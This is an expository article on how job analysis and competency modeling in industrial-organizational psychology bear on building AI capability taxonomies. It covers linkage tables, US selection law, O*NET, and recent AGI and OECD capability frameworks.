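# What Occupational Competency Modeling Teaches About Building AI Capability Taxonomies

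## Job analysis, competency models and AI capability evaluations

Job analysis is the systematic collection of information about what a job involves and what it requires of the worker. It is part of industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work, and employers use it to decide whom to hire, what to teach them and how much to pay them. Competency modeling is a newer and looser method that describes workers by a short list of broad attributes, such as communication or strategic thinking, which an organization applies across many jobs.

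Similarly, people who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems now divide what a system might be able to do into categories, write tests for each one and report the results under its name. The list of categories is called a capability taxonomy. Psychologists have built, tested and argued over lists of human attributes for decades, and many of the problems with those lists could recur in capability taxonomies.

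### What job analysis is for

A job analyst typically watches people work, interviews them and their supervisors, and then surveys a larger group. The analyst uses the results to list the job's tasks and the knowledge, skills, abilities and other characteristics (KSAOs) a person needs to do them. Each task statement briefly describes a specific, observable piece of work. Raymond (2018), in *Integrating Competency Modeling with Traditional Job and Practice Analysis*, gives an example from medicine. Physicians sometimes have the task of discussing end-of-life care with a terminally ill patient, and doing it well takes empathy, one of the "other characteristics". Analysts ask subject-matter experts, who know the work well enough to rate it, to confirm such connections one by one. They call each documented judgment that a task needs a particular attribute a linkage.

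Getting from the first list to the second requires an inference, and psychologists have disagreed about whether that step counts as job analysis. Sanchez and Levine (2001), in *The analysis of work in the twentieth and twentyfirst centuries*, think it does, but they want analysts to keep the description of observable work separate from the derivation of human attributes. The separation is useful in practice because observing nurses on a ward can settle a disagreement about whether they change dressings, but not one about whether the job requires resilience.

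Personnel departments use the results in most of their work. Hiring tests sample the KSAOs that applicants must already have, and training courses cover the ones they can learn later. Appraisal forms and pay scales can draw on the same material. The US Department of Labor publishes descriptions of this kind for whole occupations in its O*NET database.

Job analysis also serves as a legal defense. When a rejected applicant challenges a test in a US court, the employer may have to show that the test relates to the job. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which federal agencies issued in 1978, call for a documented job analysis. *Competency Modeling Documentation* (Stetz and Chmielewski, 2015) explains that courts have given the guidelines great weight although they are not law. In *Thomas v. City of Evanston* (1985), the city said it had done more work on its test than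 its records showed, but the judge held that it had not met its burden of proof.

The US Office of Personnel Management, OPM (2026), removed the guidelines from federal hiring regulations after the Justice Department concluded in a June 9, 2026 opinion that they were unlawful because they encouraged race-conscious decisions. The new rule still requires employment practices to be based on sound job analysis. According to the National Law Review, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against job discrimination, also plans to rescind the guidelines, though putting the plan on its agenda does not change the law.

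### McClelland and the turn to competencies

Competency modeling goes back to a lecture that the Harvard psychologist David McClelland gave in 1971 at the Educational Testing Service, which ran the main US college entrance test. McClelland criticized intelligence testing, and in the published paper, *Testing for Competence Rather Than for "Intelligence"* (1973), he argued that aptitude tests predict school grades because school sets similar exercises, and that neither the tests nor the grades predict much else. A colleague had admired one test manual for its 4,096 validity coefficients, which measure how well a test predicts an outcome, but McClelland found that almost all of them concerned course grades. He also compared eight straight-A students he had taught with eight who had barely passed, and could not tell the two groups apart by their careers some fifteen years later.

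Where test scores correlated with success at work, McClelland suspected that social class produced both. Applicants to the Boston police had to take a three-hour intelligence test and know words like "quell" and "lexicon", but he saw no solid evidence that knowing such words made anyone a better policeman.

McClelland's remedy was criterion sampling, which means testing people on samples of the performance of interest. A driving test, for example, shows whether someone can drive. To design a test for selecting police officers, a tester would follow an officer around, list what he does and draw the test from that list. This is essentially job analysis, and McClelland saw that covering every occupation this way would take hundreds or thousands of tests. A 1960s project had identified more than 50 separate skills for a woodworking apprentice alone, including "measures angles". The same project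 could list the manual skills of a service station attendant but had no simple measure of whether the attendant was pleasant to customers. McClelland therefore proposed testing broader competencies that matter across many jobs and much of life, such as communication skills and patience.

That last step loses some of the advantage gained in the first. A driving test is convincing because it resembles driving, but there is no single performance that a test of patience could resemble. The psychologist must again infer a hidden attribute from a few exercises, which was McClelland's complaint about intelligence tests.

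The evidence for McClelland's wider claims has not held up well either. *A reconsideration of testing for competence rather than for intelligence* (Barrett and Depinet, 1991) reviewed the literature on five of them, including the claim that competencies would predict important behavior better than traditional tests do, and found only limited support. McClelland himself cited some contrary evidence, a review of 50 years of research in which intelligence scores correlated .42 with success in training and .23 with job performance (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). He set it aside because its author had not named his sources or said how he measured job performance, which is a fair objection. He also had a large study to cite in his favor. In 1959 Thorndike and Hagen had computed 12,000 correlations between aptitude scores and later success at work, for more than 10,000 people, and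 found no more significant ones than chance would produce. Defenders of the tests attribute such results to occupations turning away low scorers, which leaves too narrow a range of scores for a relationship to show.

Businesses took up the idea anyway. Raymond credits a 1990 article in the *Harvard Business Review*, "The Core Competence of the Corporation", about the strengths of whole companies. Personnel managers then borrowed the word for individual workers. By one estimate from 2013, 70 to 80 percent of Fortune 500 companies used competency models. Voss, Falcone and colleagues repeat the figure in *Competency Modeling* (2022), but they all worked for consulting firms, so they had some interest in its being high. The practice spread faster than agreement on what the word means. *Job/Task/Work Analysis/Competency Modeling and Classification* (2018), teaching material from the Society for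 Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), still lists "identifying exactly what is meant by a 'competency'" as work to be done.

### How competency modeling differs from job analysis

By the late 1990s many psychologists worried that competency modeling was displacing the more careful practice of job analysis, and SIOP set up a task force. *The practice of competency modeling* (Shippmann, Ash and colleagues, 2000) reports on its two years of work. The task force drew on a literature review and 37 interviews with experts to compare the two approaches on a ten-dimension Level of Rigor Scale, which includes how the analyst collects information, whether anyone checks the reliability of the results, and how well the analyst documents the procedure. Job analysis scored higher on every dimension except the link to business goals and strategy, where competency modeling scored higher.

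The task force was judging typical practice at the time and did not compare the results of the two methods on the same job. It also found that competency modeling varied far more in quality between projects than job analysis did. About a decade later, Campion, Fink and colleagues (2011), in *Doing Competencies Well*, went back to six of the original experts and concluded that rigor was still a concern, though they do not think competency modeling is inherently less rigorous. Consultants without training in research methods did most of the early projects, and competency modelers can use the job analyst's tools.

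Campion and colleagues define a competency model as a collection of KSAOs needed for effective performance in the jobs in question, which could almost describe the second half of a job analysis. What differs is mainly the direction of work. A job analyst starts from tasks and reasons towards what the job needs. A competency modeler starts from the outcome the organization wants, say growth in sales, and works back to the attributes that would produce it. Campion and colleagues list ten differences and Raymond eight, with a good deal of overlap. These are the main ones:

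| | Job analysis | Competency modeling |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Describe work as people now do it | Influence how people work |
| Starts with | Workers and their daily tasks | Executives and business goals |
| Time | The present job | The present job and expected future needs |
| Reach | What makes one job distinctive | What many jobs have in common |
| Typical category | A narrow area of knowledge or skill | A bundle of several attributes |
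| Standard | A competent worker | A top performer |

Competency modeling has advantages over job analysis. Executives read competency models but mostly ignore job analyses. Campion and colleagues describe competency modeling as a "Trojan Horse" that gets job analysis into management decisions. A company can also hire, train and promote people based on one set of attributes, whereas separate job analyses might leave it with several.

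The drawback of competency models is their vagueness. Raymond points out that "communication skills" includes agreeableness, conscientiousness and empathy as well as fluency with language, so a single score for it could mean several things. Under a Canadian framework, physicians should "appreciate the possibility of competing interests" between the communities they serve and other populations. This goal is uncontroversial, but it is hard to see how an examiner would assess it.

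The builders of an AI capability taxonomy can start from records of actual tasks, as a job analyst would, or work back from outcomes that matter to a developer or a government. Working back from outcomes is more likely to produce a list that decision makers will read, but psychologists found weaker checks on this approach when it was used to describe jobs.

### What AI evaluators test

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The tasks might be multiple-choice chemistry questions, or bug reports from real software projects, where the model has to repair the code and pass the project's own tests. Evaluators run the model on every task and usually report a single figure, such as the percentage it got right. That figure covers only those tasks under the conditions of the test, including the instructions the model received, the number of attempts it had, and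 any tools it could use, such as a web browser. The broader claim that the model is "good at chemistry" is an inference from that figure.

A general-capability evaluation is meant to describe what a system can do across many kinds of task. Companies use the results to choose a model, and researchers use them to track progress. A dangerous-capability evaluation is narrower and tests whether a system can do things that would enable severe harm, such as guiding an untrained person through making a biological weapon or breaking into an electricity company's network. Its designers start from a threat model, which describes how the harm could happen, who would cause it and what they would need. A developer may also have committed in advance to a capability threshold, a level of capability at which it will add safeguards or restrictions.

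To describe a system's general capabilities, evaluators want a representative spread of tasks and conditions close to ordinary use, and an average is a sensible summary. When they test for a dangerous capability, one success in twenty attempts may be enough to matter, because an attacker can try again. Evaluators therefore try to get the system's best performance by supplying good tools, allowing many attempts, and sometimes retraining the model to stop refusing harmful requests. If they have not tried hard, a low score is weak evidence of safety. A high score can also mislead, since a model may pass a written virology exam and still be of little help to someone working in a laboratory.

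### Constructs, reliability and validity

Both fields need a vocabulary for the distance between a score and the thing people take it to show, and psychology supplies one.

A construct is an attribute that people cannot observe directly and must infer from performance. For example, people infer that a neighbor is physically fit when they see her take the stairs two at a time without panting. Reasoning is also a construct, both in people and in AI systems.

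Reliability is the consistency of a measurement. A bathroom scale is unreliable if it shows 70 kilograms and then 74 a minute later. When the measurement is a person's judgment, the usual concern is inter-rater reliability, which is how consistently different raters rate the same thing. For example, two examiners watching the same driving test should agree on whether the learner passed.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the attribute it is named after. If a child who has just moved to a new country fails a mathematics test made up of long word problems, the test may have measured her grasp of the language. Similarly, if the answers to a "reasoning" benchmark were in a model's training data, the model's score at least partly reflects memory.

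Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test. A driving test has criterion validity if people who pass with high marks later have fewer accidents.

A measurement can have one of these properties and lack another. A scale that always reads three kilograms too heavy is perfectly reliable but wrong. A test can also predict success without anyone knowing why. In McClelland's example from pilot selection, whether an applicant played the piano as a boy might turn out to predict success in flight training, perhaps because it reflects mechanical ability, social class, or diligence in practicing. The question has criterion validity only until applicants learn about it, because then anyone who wants to fly can claim to have played. A benchmark that predicts useful work for reasons nobody understands could fail in much the same way when developers begin to train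 their models towards it.

### Why compare the two fields

Stetz and Chmielewski describe validation as collecting and documenting evidence for one's assertions. They say that any personnel decision that uses a competency model rests on two assertions. The first is that the model represents the job. The second, which needs its own evidence, is that the hiring test, or anything else the employer builds on the model, also relates to the job.

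AI evaluators make the same two assertions, usually with less documentation. They assume that their list of capabilities covers the work or harm in question, and that their tests, and the decisions based on the scores, fit the list. In both fields, people use a small sample of performance to infer an attribute they cannot observe, and acting on that inference has consequences. McClelland's applicant in Boston is kept out of a police career by a vocabulary test. A developer that misjudges a model may release a dangerous one or withhold a useful one.

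The methods of competency modeling probably transfer to AI better than its lists of competencies do. Employers can use short tests because people's abilities tend to be correlated. Someone who parks and merges well in a driving test, for example, can generally manage a roundabout the next day. An AI system, however, may solve problems that defeat most graduates and then fail at something any clerk could do. Abilities that are correlated in people may therefore not be in a model, and evaluators have to check whether they are before relying on a category that groups them.

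## From a job to a list of skills: the occupational procedure

An analyst who watches a programmer at work sees someone reading, typing and running tests, and has to infer the skills behind this. Task-based job analysis divides that inference into steps small enough to check. Experts first say which tasks matter and then which attributes those tasks need. Lievens, Sanchez and De Corte (2004), in *Easing the inferential leap in competency modeling*, call this indirect estimation. In direct estimation, which most competency modeling uses, experts skip the tasks and rate the attributes for the job as a whole.

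### Tasks and critical incidents

The analyst starts by drafting task statements from observation, interviews and manuals. A useful statement names an action and its object, and often the purpose, as in "compares invoices with delivery notes to find missing items". "Handles invoices" is too vague, because two clerks could both say they do it and mean quite different work. One job can easily produce a hundred statements. Job holders then correct the list and add any missing tasks.

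A task list shows what people normally do but not what separates good work from bad. For that, analysts collect critical incidents, which are reports of something a person did that clearly helped or harmed the result. *The critical incident technique* (Flanagan, 1954) describes the method, which grew out of US Army Air Forces research on selecting aircrew in the Second World War. Researchers had reviewed the official reasons why 1,000 trainee pilots failed in 1941 and found phrases such as "poor judgment" and "lack of inherent flying ability", which are little help in designing a test. Flanagan wanted witnesses to describe what the person actually did, what led up to it and what followed. His rule of thumb was to stop collecting incidents when another hundred added only two or three new kinds of behavior.

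Critical incidents are a poor guide to routine work because people remember emergencies better than ordinary days. *The Critical Incident Technique in Job Behavior Research* therefore presents them as a complement to task analysis. Competency modelers use a similar tool, the behavioral event interview. Campion and colleagues concede that an experienced psychologist may see it as little more than critical incidents, but it goes into greater depth, usually with senior executives, and gives more weight to the thinking behind the actions.

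### Rating and linking

Experts next rate each task, usually for importance and frequency. These ratings can differ widely. An airline pilot may never have to land with a failed engine but must be able to. The analyst drops the tasks that fall below a chosen cutoff, and the experts propose KSAOs for the rest. They then judge, for each pair of task and KSAO, whether a person could do the task adequately without that KSAO. The analyst removes any KSAO that isn't linked to an important task. A job with 100 tasks and 40 KSAOs has 4,000 such pairs, so analysts often group the tasks into about a dozen duties first.

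Suppose an analyst is studying the job of a programmer who maintains a piece of software and fixes the flaws that users report. Ten experienced maintainers rate four tasks for importance from 1 to 5, and the analyst drops any task that averages below 3. The maintainers then consider four KSAOs, and the analyst links a KSAO to a task when at least seven of the ten say the task needs it. The numbers in this table are invented. Each cell gives the number of maintainers who say the task needs the KSAO, and the task's average importance is in parentheses.

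| KSAO | Reproduce the reported flaw (4.5) | Find the code that causes it (4.8) | Write and test a fix (4.7) | Publicize the new version (2.2) | Links to important tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading unfamiliar code | 4 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Knowledge of the project's testing tools | 9 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Persuasive writing | 0 | 0 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Creativity | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

Persuasive writing has one strong link, but it is to a task that did not make the cut, so the analyst drops both. (Normally the analyst would drop the task before the linking starts. It is in the table only to show the effect.) The analyst also drops creativity, because no more than six of the ten see a need for it in any one task, though most of them might have called it essential if asked about the job as a whole.

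That leaves two KSAOs with links. If new maintainers learn the project's testing tools in their first few weeks, that knowledge belongs in the training plan, not a hiring test. The only KSAO left to test applicants on is reading unfamiliar code, because the experts linked it to two important tasks and newcomers must already have it.

The procedure does not require a cutoff of seven. With a cutoff of five, creativity would be linked to writing a fix and would stay on the list. The table lets a critic find the exact judgment to dispute, rather than only disagree with the statement "maintainers need creativity."

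The table is also only as complete as its list of tasks. Suppose an analyst collects an incident in which a maintainer corrected a flaw in one file but left the same mistake in two others, where an attacker found it a month later. None of the four tasks covers searching the rest of the code for the same mistake, so the analyst has to add that task and repeat the linking. A coding benchmark that checks only whether the reported flaw is gone would have the same gap.

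### Why US selection law asked for links

The legal demand for linkages goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) recounts. The company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Supreme Court held that the company had violated Title VII, the employment section of the Civil Rights Act, even without intent to discriminate. The Uniform Guidelines of 1978 built on this ruling by treating a selection procedure that disadvantages a racial, ethnic or sex group as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it.

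The guidelines call for demonstrable links between the attributes in a test and important job behaviors, because otherwise an employer could defend any test by naming a virtue and declaring that the job needs it. They are strictest when an employer relies on content validity, the argument that the test is a sample of the job. The relevant section, which Corada's *Technical standards for content validity studies* reproduces, requires that the skill be defined operationally, in terms of observable work, and that it be a necessary prerequisite for doing the job successfully. Employers may not use this argument for skills that people learn on the job, or for tests of traits such as intelligence, common sense, judgment and leadership. For those they need other evidence, for example that high scorers later perform better. Lievens and colleagues considered competency modeling problematic under the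 guidelines because experts often choose the competencies without detailed task statements, and so cannot show how they are linked to important job behaviors.

The law is now moving the other way. In the June opinion against the guidelines, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel also concluded that selection procedures are presumptively job-related and that only irrational or arbitrary ones with no plausible connection to the job can create liability. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission projected in its agenda that its planned rescission would become final in November 2026 and take effect in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. Title VII still requires employers to show that a challenged practice with a disparate impact is "job related for the position in question", and experts interviewed in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer,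 2026) told employers not to abandon validation studies. Whatever the courts decide, there is a scientific reason to record links, because an employer who has no record of why an attribute is on the list cannot tell when to remove it.

### Choosing competencies from a library

A competency library is a ready-made list of attributes with definitions. In a typical project, experts read a broad description of the job and an account of the organization's strategy, then pick the entries that seem to apply. Lievens and colleagues used a commercial library of 67 competencies printed on cards. Raters had to sort 6 cards into "essential for success", 16 into "very important", 23 into "nice to have", 16 into "less important" and 6 into "not important". The quotas stop raters from calling everything essential, but they also give every job six essential competencies, however many it needs. A linkage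 table has no quota, so the list is empty if the experts see no links.

The inference here is larger because it happens all at once. To decide whether a software maintainer needs patience, a rater has to recall what maintainers do over a year, judge which parts of it matter, work out how patience bears on each part, and combine the answers into one placement. The student raters in one of the Lievens studies sorted the cards for three jobs in about two and a half hours, or roughly 45 seconds a card. With so much to judge in so little time, a rater may fall back on a general idea of what programmers are like. Lievens and colleagues expected task statements to help by giving raters something concrete to judge from. When they gave such statements to experts in a real company, the experts agreed with each other more.

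Campion and colleagues point out that competency libraries save time, keep wording consistent across an organization and make it less likely that someone will overlook an important competency. They also make it easy to choose too many. One co-author gave leaders a long list in a survey, and many of them picked so many competencies that the researchers had to step in and accept only those that were tied to the organization's objectives and distinguished high performers from low ones.

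Starting from strategy also lets an organization plan for work that does not exist yet and so cannot be observed. When the US State Department revised its competency model, it used five detailed scenarios of the future from a project that had interviewed hundreds of experts. In one scenario, China and the rest of Asia dominated the world economy. Groups of about 10 to 12 foreign service officers read a scenario in advance, brainstormed the competencies it would require, and rated how the scenario would affect the competencies in the current model. This is more disciplined than picking cards, though the officers' answers are still limited by how well they can picture the future.

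### Abilities that cut across jobs

Neither linkage tables nor libraries specify where the names of the attributes come from. If experts propose "creativity", a linkage table can show that no task needs it, but not whether creativity is one attribute or several. From the 1950s on, the American psychologist Edwin Fleishman tried to settle such questions by experiment. He gave large groups of people, many of them in the Air Force, sets of tasks such as following a moving target with a pointer or fitting pins into small holes. He used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tasks on which the same people tend to do well. People who are quick with the pins are usually also quick at assembling small washers, but not necessarily good at holding an arm steady. Fleishman therefore treated finger dexterity and arm-hand steadiness as separate abilities.

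He combined his own results with other people's research on thinking and perception to produce a list of about fifty abilities, from written comprehension and deductive reasoning to stamina and night vision. To describe a job, raters judge how much of each ability it requires on a seven-point scale, with familiar tasks as anchors. On the scale for written comprehension, understanding highway signs is near the bottom, an apartment lease is in the middle, and a repair manual for missile guidance systems is near the top. These anchors give raters a common standard, which words like "high" and "moderate" do not.

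This ability-requirements approach gives the categories better support than expert opinion does, but people still estimate directly which abilities a particular job requires. Fleishman's own experiments also showed that the abilities a task requires depend partly on how often the person has done it. On a test that required people to coordinate a stick and pedals, spatial abilities predicted performance early on, but their influence faded with practice, and motor abilities and skill specific to the test became the main influences. Factor analysis also works from differences between people, so an ability that everyone in the sample had to the same degree would not appear in the results. A list of this kind may therefore omit things that every person can do and a machine cannot.

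The Labor Department adopted a version of Fleishman's list when it built O*NET in the 1990s to replace the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*. The plan for what O*NET records about each occupation is called the content model, and it has six parts:

| Part of the content model | What it covers | Example for software developers |
|---|---|---|
| Worker characteristics | Abilities, interests, values and work styles | Deductive reasoning |
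| Worker requirements | Skills, knowledge and education | Programming |
| Experience requirements | Training, past experience and licenses | Years in a related job |
| Occupational requirements | General work activities and working conditions | Working with computers |
| Workforce characteristics | Pay and employment outlook | Projected growth in jobs |
| Occupation-specific information | Tasks, tools and technology | Correcting errors in existing software |

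Tasks are specific to an occupation, but abilities, skills and general work activities have the same names and scales across occupations, so a user can compare a nurse with an electrician. Raters score most of these descriptors for importance (1 to 5) and level (0 to 7). For example, speaking is important for both lawyers and paralegals, but lawyers need a higher level because they argue cases in court.

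In O*NET, job holders mostly rate the tasks, activities and knowledge in their own occupation. Trained analysts rate the abilities and skills, using written information about what people in the occupation do. One argument for this division of labor, reported by Lievens and colleagues, is that many workers have never distinguished their own attributes from those their job requires. A surgeon with an excellent memory, for example, may believe that surgery requires one. Although the analysts see task information, their ratings apply to the whole occupation and not to single tasks.

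### Checking lists that start from other lists

Two recent projects tried to make competency modeling more rigorous without going back to task statements. *A Systematic Review of Evidence-based General Competency Models* (Arribas-Aguila, Castaño and Martínez-Arias, 2024) merged existing lists into one. Database searches returned 14,541 results. Removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, adding reports from publishers and agencies, and excluding models without empirical support left 27 studies, which contained 23 separate lists with 427 entries. The review left out O*NET because its detail is closer to job analysis than to competency modeling.

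They then discarded 127 entries, most of which had ranked below the top ten in surveys of what employers and graduates think matters for getting and keeping a job. Two reviewers independently sorted the other 300 into competencies, starting from a Spanish model called CompeTEA and adding a category when none of the existing ones fit. A competency had to appear in at least two studies to stay, which eliminated assertiveness and risk management. The final taxonomy had 36 competencies, 22 from CompeTEA and 14 new, and teamwork was the most common.

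To check the sorting, Arribas-Aguila and colleagues compared the two reviewers' decisions. The reviewers agreed on 97.3 percent of the entries, with a kappa of .947, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when agreement is perfect. This is good evidence that two careful people can sort the labels the same way, but it doesn't show that any job requires the 36 competencies. The researchers state that the competencies' real importance remains to be established. About a third of the papers gave no definitions, so the reviewers had to sort those lists by name alone.

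The choice of starting point also matters. The paper's lead author co-wrote CompeTEA, and the authors acknowledge that another reference model might have produced a different taxonomy. They still regard the overlap between lists as evidence that some competencies are common to most jobs. This may be right, but they also note that people who build general models often search the literature for earlier ones. If one list borrows "teamwork" from another, its appearance in both adds little evidence that most jobs require it.

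In *Exploring a New Competency Modeling Process with Large Language Models*, Du, Xin and Wang (2026) checked their competency model against people's performance. They held behavioral event interviews with 40 team leaders at a software outsourcing company (18 high performers and 22 average performers). Each leader talked for about two hours and described at least three important events. A language model then extracted what the leaders had done and thought during these events, and a further pass merged the results and removed errors.

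Du and colleagues then matched these extracts to a later edition of the library Lievens and colleagues had used, which groups 67 competencies into 20 clusters. They turned each extract and each cluster definition into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and measured how close each extract was to each definition. A leader's score on a cluster was the closeness of the "doing" text plus a weight times the closeness of the "thinking" text. The program set the weight to make leaders' scores similar within each performance group and different between groups. The weight was 12.23, so thoughts counted about twelve times as much as actions. The clusters with the largest gaps between high and average performers, including "acting with honor and character," became the competency model.

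To test the procedure, Du and colleagues built the model on 30 leaders and used it to rank the other 10. They did this four times, so that each leader was in a test group once. The model did best with nine clusters, when it scored a high performer above an average one in about 71.5 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The rank correlation with actual performance was .35. Companies rarely test competency models this way because they find it too expensive.

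The result is probably too favorable, though. Du and colleagues tried every number of clusters from five to ten and reported the best result from the same test groups. With only ten leaders in a group, luck can also change the figures a good deal. The performance ratings covered the three months before the grouping, so the test does not show that the scores predict later performance.

Du and colleagues also had three human experts do the extraction instead of the language model, with the other steps unchanged. With the 20 clusters, the experts did about as well, at 72.1 percent, and five of their six key clusters were among the language model's nine. But when the experts' extracts were scored against the 67 individual competencies, or against a different library of 38, the figure dropped to 50 percent, no better than guessing. The figure for the language model's extracts stayed between 69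 and 73 percent in all three cases. Du and colleagues conclude that the language model's results are less affected by a change of library. However, the 67 competencies are the same library as the 20 clusters at a finer level of detail, and it is odd that the experts' extracts predict performance well at one level and not at all at the other. With 40 people, some of these differences could easily be noise.

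## From human abilities and jobs to a list of general AI capabilities

A job analyst can learn what software maintenance requires by watching maintainers work and asking experienced ones. An AI system that answers tax questions, writes wedding speeches and repairs code has no single job to study, so recent lists of general AI capabilities start from theories of the human mind, the work people do for pay, or the questions in existing benchmarks.

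### Lists that start from the mind

The most direct borrowing is from intelligence testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as a well-educated adult's. It specifies those abilities using Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which arranges mental abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning in the middle, and more than 80 narrow abilities, such as spatial scanning, at the bottom. Psychologists built the theory over a century by factor analysis, the method behind Fleishman's list, and almost all major intelligence tests given to one person at a time now draw on it.

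Hendrycks and colleagues turn the theory into ten domains worth 10 percent each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing, and speed. A tester gives the system tasks adapted from human tests and adds up the points. A total of 100 percent counts as AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27 percent, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories.

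*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a framework for judging claims about AGI, credits the approach with preventing people from quietly dropping domains where a favored system does badly, because the domains come from an existing theory. It also separates the theory's independent origin from the choices people made when they applied it to AI, such as how to adapt the tests and weight the results.

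As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) recounts, the psychologist Kevin McGrew's version of CHC theory has 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues (including McGrew) excluded six physical or sensory ones. The remaining ten don't exactly match the ten domains in the AGI definition. McGrew's list has a single ability for long-term storage and retrieval, which the definition splits into two domains, so long-term memory counts for a fifth of the total score. If it were one domain, scored as the average of its two halves, GPT-5 would have scored about 61 percent. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), another framework for interpreting AI performance, draws on the same theory but keeps only five domains, including sensory and motor ability, so the theory evidently doesn't determine a particular list for machines.

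The evidence for the theory comes from people, and AI systems' scores need not group in the same way. GPT-5 does well at mathematics but cannot store new memories, a combination that would suggest a neurological disorder in a person.

Google DeepMind's list, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), draws on more kinds of research: laboratory experiments, brain imaging, studies of patients and computer models of thinking. Studies of patients are especially useful because they can reveal the universal abilities that factor analysis misses. A brain injury can take away one of these abilities and leave the rest intact.

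The result is ten "cognitive faculties." Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking), and executive functions such as planning. Problem solving and social cognition are composites that draw on several of the others. Burnell and colleagues included each faculty because they judge that research on human thinking shows it to be important for intelligent behavior. They also made some adjustments for machines, such as listing "text perception" separately because people take in text through their eyes or fingertips, while a language model receives it directly.

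Burnell and colleagues call the list a starting point and the importance of the ten faculties a hypothesis. They propose that testers write new tasks for each faculty and keep them private, so that no system could have trained on the answers. A representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks with the same tools, and a system's score on a faculty would be the percentage of these adults it outperforms. Existing benchmarks have large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition, so nobody can draw up a full profile from them, and the three profiles in the paper are of hypothetical systems. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that is weak in one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, but they acknowledge that researchers have yet to demonstrate this connection.

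### Lists that start from work

A work psychologist would more naturally begin with jobs. Dorsey and Oppler, of the Human Resources Research Organization in the United States, proposed this to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which was looking for a way to compare AI with human skills. Their plan has four steps:

1. Choose a database that describes the whole economy in common terms. They suggest O*NET.
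2. Pick one occupation from each of its 23 job families or 16 career clusters, preferring occupations that have a certification exam.
3. Have experts judge what AI can do, using descriptions that range from very specific to very general.
4. Compare the judgments to see which parts of each job AI could take over, and whether the general descriptions lead to the same conclusions as the specific ones.

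The third step takes most of the work. Exam questions are at the specific end of the range, such as one for car mechanics about what makes a flapping sound near the front of an engine. A correct answer is good evidence about engine repair but almost none about nursing. Covering roughly 1,000 occupations with 160 questions each would require 160,000 expert judgments, while a sample of 16 occupations would require 2,560. O*NET's 52 abilities, 35 skills and 33 areas of knowledge are at the general end. For these, experts would mark the highest point on each scale that an AI system could reach with a given development budget. Each judgment applies to every occupation that needs the ability, but its exact meaning is harder to state.

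Dorsey and Oppler leave open which level is right. If ratings of abilities such as "deductive reasoning" predicted the ratings of exam questions, a few hundred judgments could replace the 160,000; otherwise, evaluators would have to keep testing job by job. They also warn that experts can agree and still be wrong, so someone has to compare the ratings with how AI systems perform on the work itself.

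The OECD had computer experts rate AI on its own tests of reading, mathematics and science, and then extended the ratings to tests that certify workers for occupations (*AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2*, 2023). But the indicators it published in June 2025 don't start from exams or O*NET descriptors. *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* gives two reasons for moving away from tasks. There are thousands or tens of thousands of them, too many for a policymaker to follow, and a typical task needs several abilities that AI may have to very different degrees.

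The OECD instead worked with 30 computer scientists, psychologists and testing experts to write nine scales. They cover language; social interaction; creativity; problem solving; learning and memory; metacognition and critical thinking; vision; handling objects; and robotic intelligence. An OECD technical volume also has a draft scale for consciousness, which the published set leaves out. Each scale has five levels. Level 1 describes problems that AI has solved, such as retrieving information the way Google Search does, and level 5 describes performance that reproduces every aspect of the human ability.

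Each capability is therefore on the list because a panel thought it covered an important part of what people do at work and elsewhere. The ratings rest on benchmarks and competitions where those exist, and on expert opinion in areas such as creativity and social interaction, which lack formal tests. Another 25 researchers reviewed the scales in late 2024. The ratings describe the best that AI in general can do, so no single system necessarily has the whole profile. The experts settled these ratings in November 2024, which makes them of little use for judging the systems of late 2026.

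All three lists claim to cover the range of human ability, but they disagree about what belongs in it:

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | One of the ten domains | Not a faculty, but testers should measure it | No scale |
| Moving a body or robot | Left out | Part of generation | Two scales |
| Attention | No separate domain | A faculty | No scale |
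| Metacognition | No separate domain | A faculty | A scale, with critical thinking |
| Creativity | Partly under memory retrieval, as fluency with ideas | Partly under executive functions | A scale |
| Understanding other people | A part of reasoning | A composite faculty | A scale |

Some of these differences are only in the labels, but the two groups really disagree about speed and robotics because they wanted their lists for different purposes. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure a mind, not the quality of its motors and sensors. The OECD wanted to inform governments about jobs, many of which involve lifting things.

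The OECD built its AI capability indicators without using occupations, then linked the indicators to occupations afterwards. *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* explains how job experts could rate the level of each capability that an occupation or task requires. It tentatively places one O*NET task for teachers, adapting lessons to students' varying needs, at level 5 for language and social interaction and level 4 for problem solving. In *The OECD AI exposure measure* (2026), the OECD uses the difference between such requirements and current AI capabilities to estimate which occupations are most exposed. By this measure, routine information processing and administrative work are closest to what AI can do.

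The OECD reversed the order of job analysis by choosing the attributes before examining the tasks. If a job depends on something none of the nine scales covers, the results will not show that gap.

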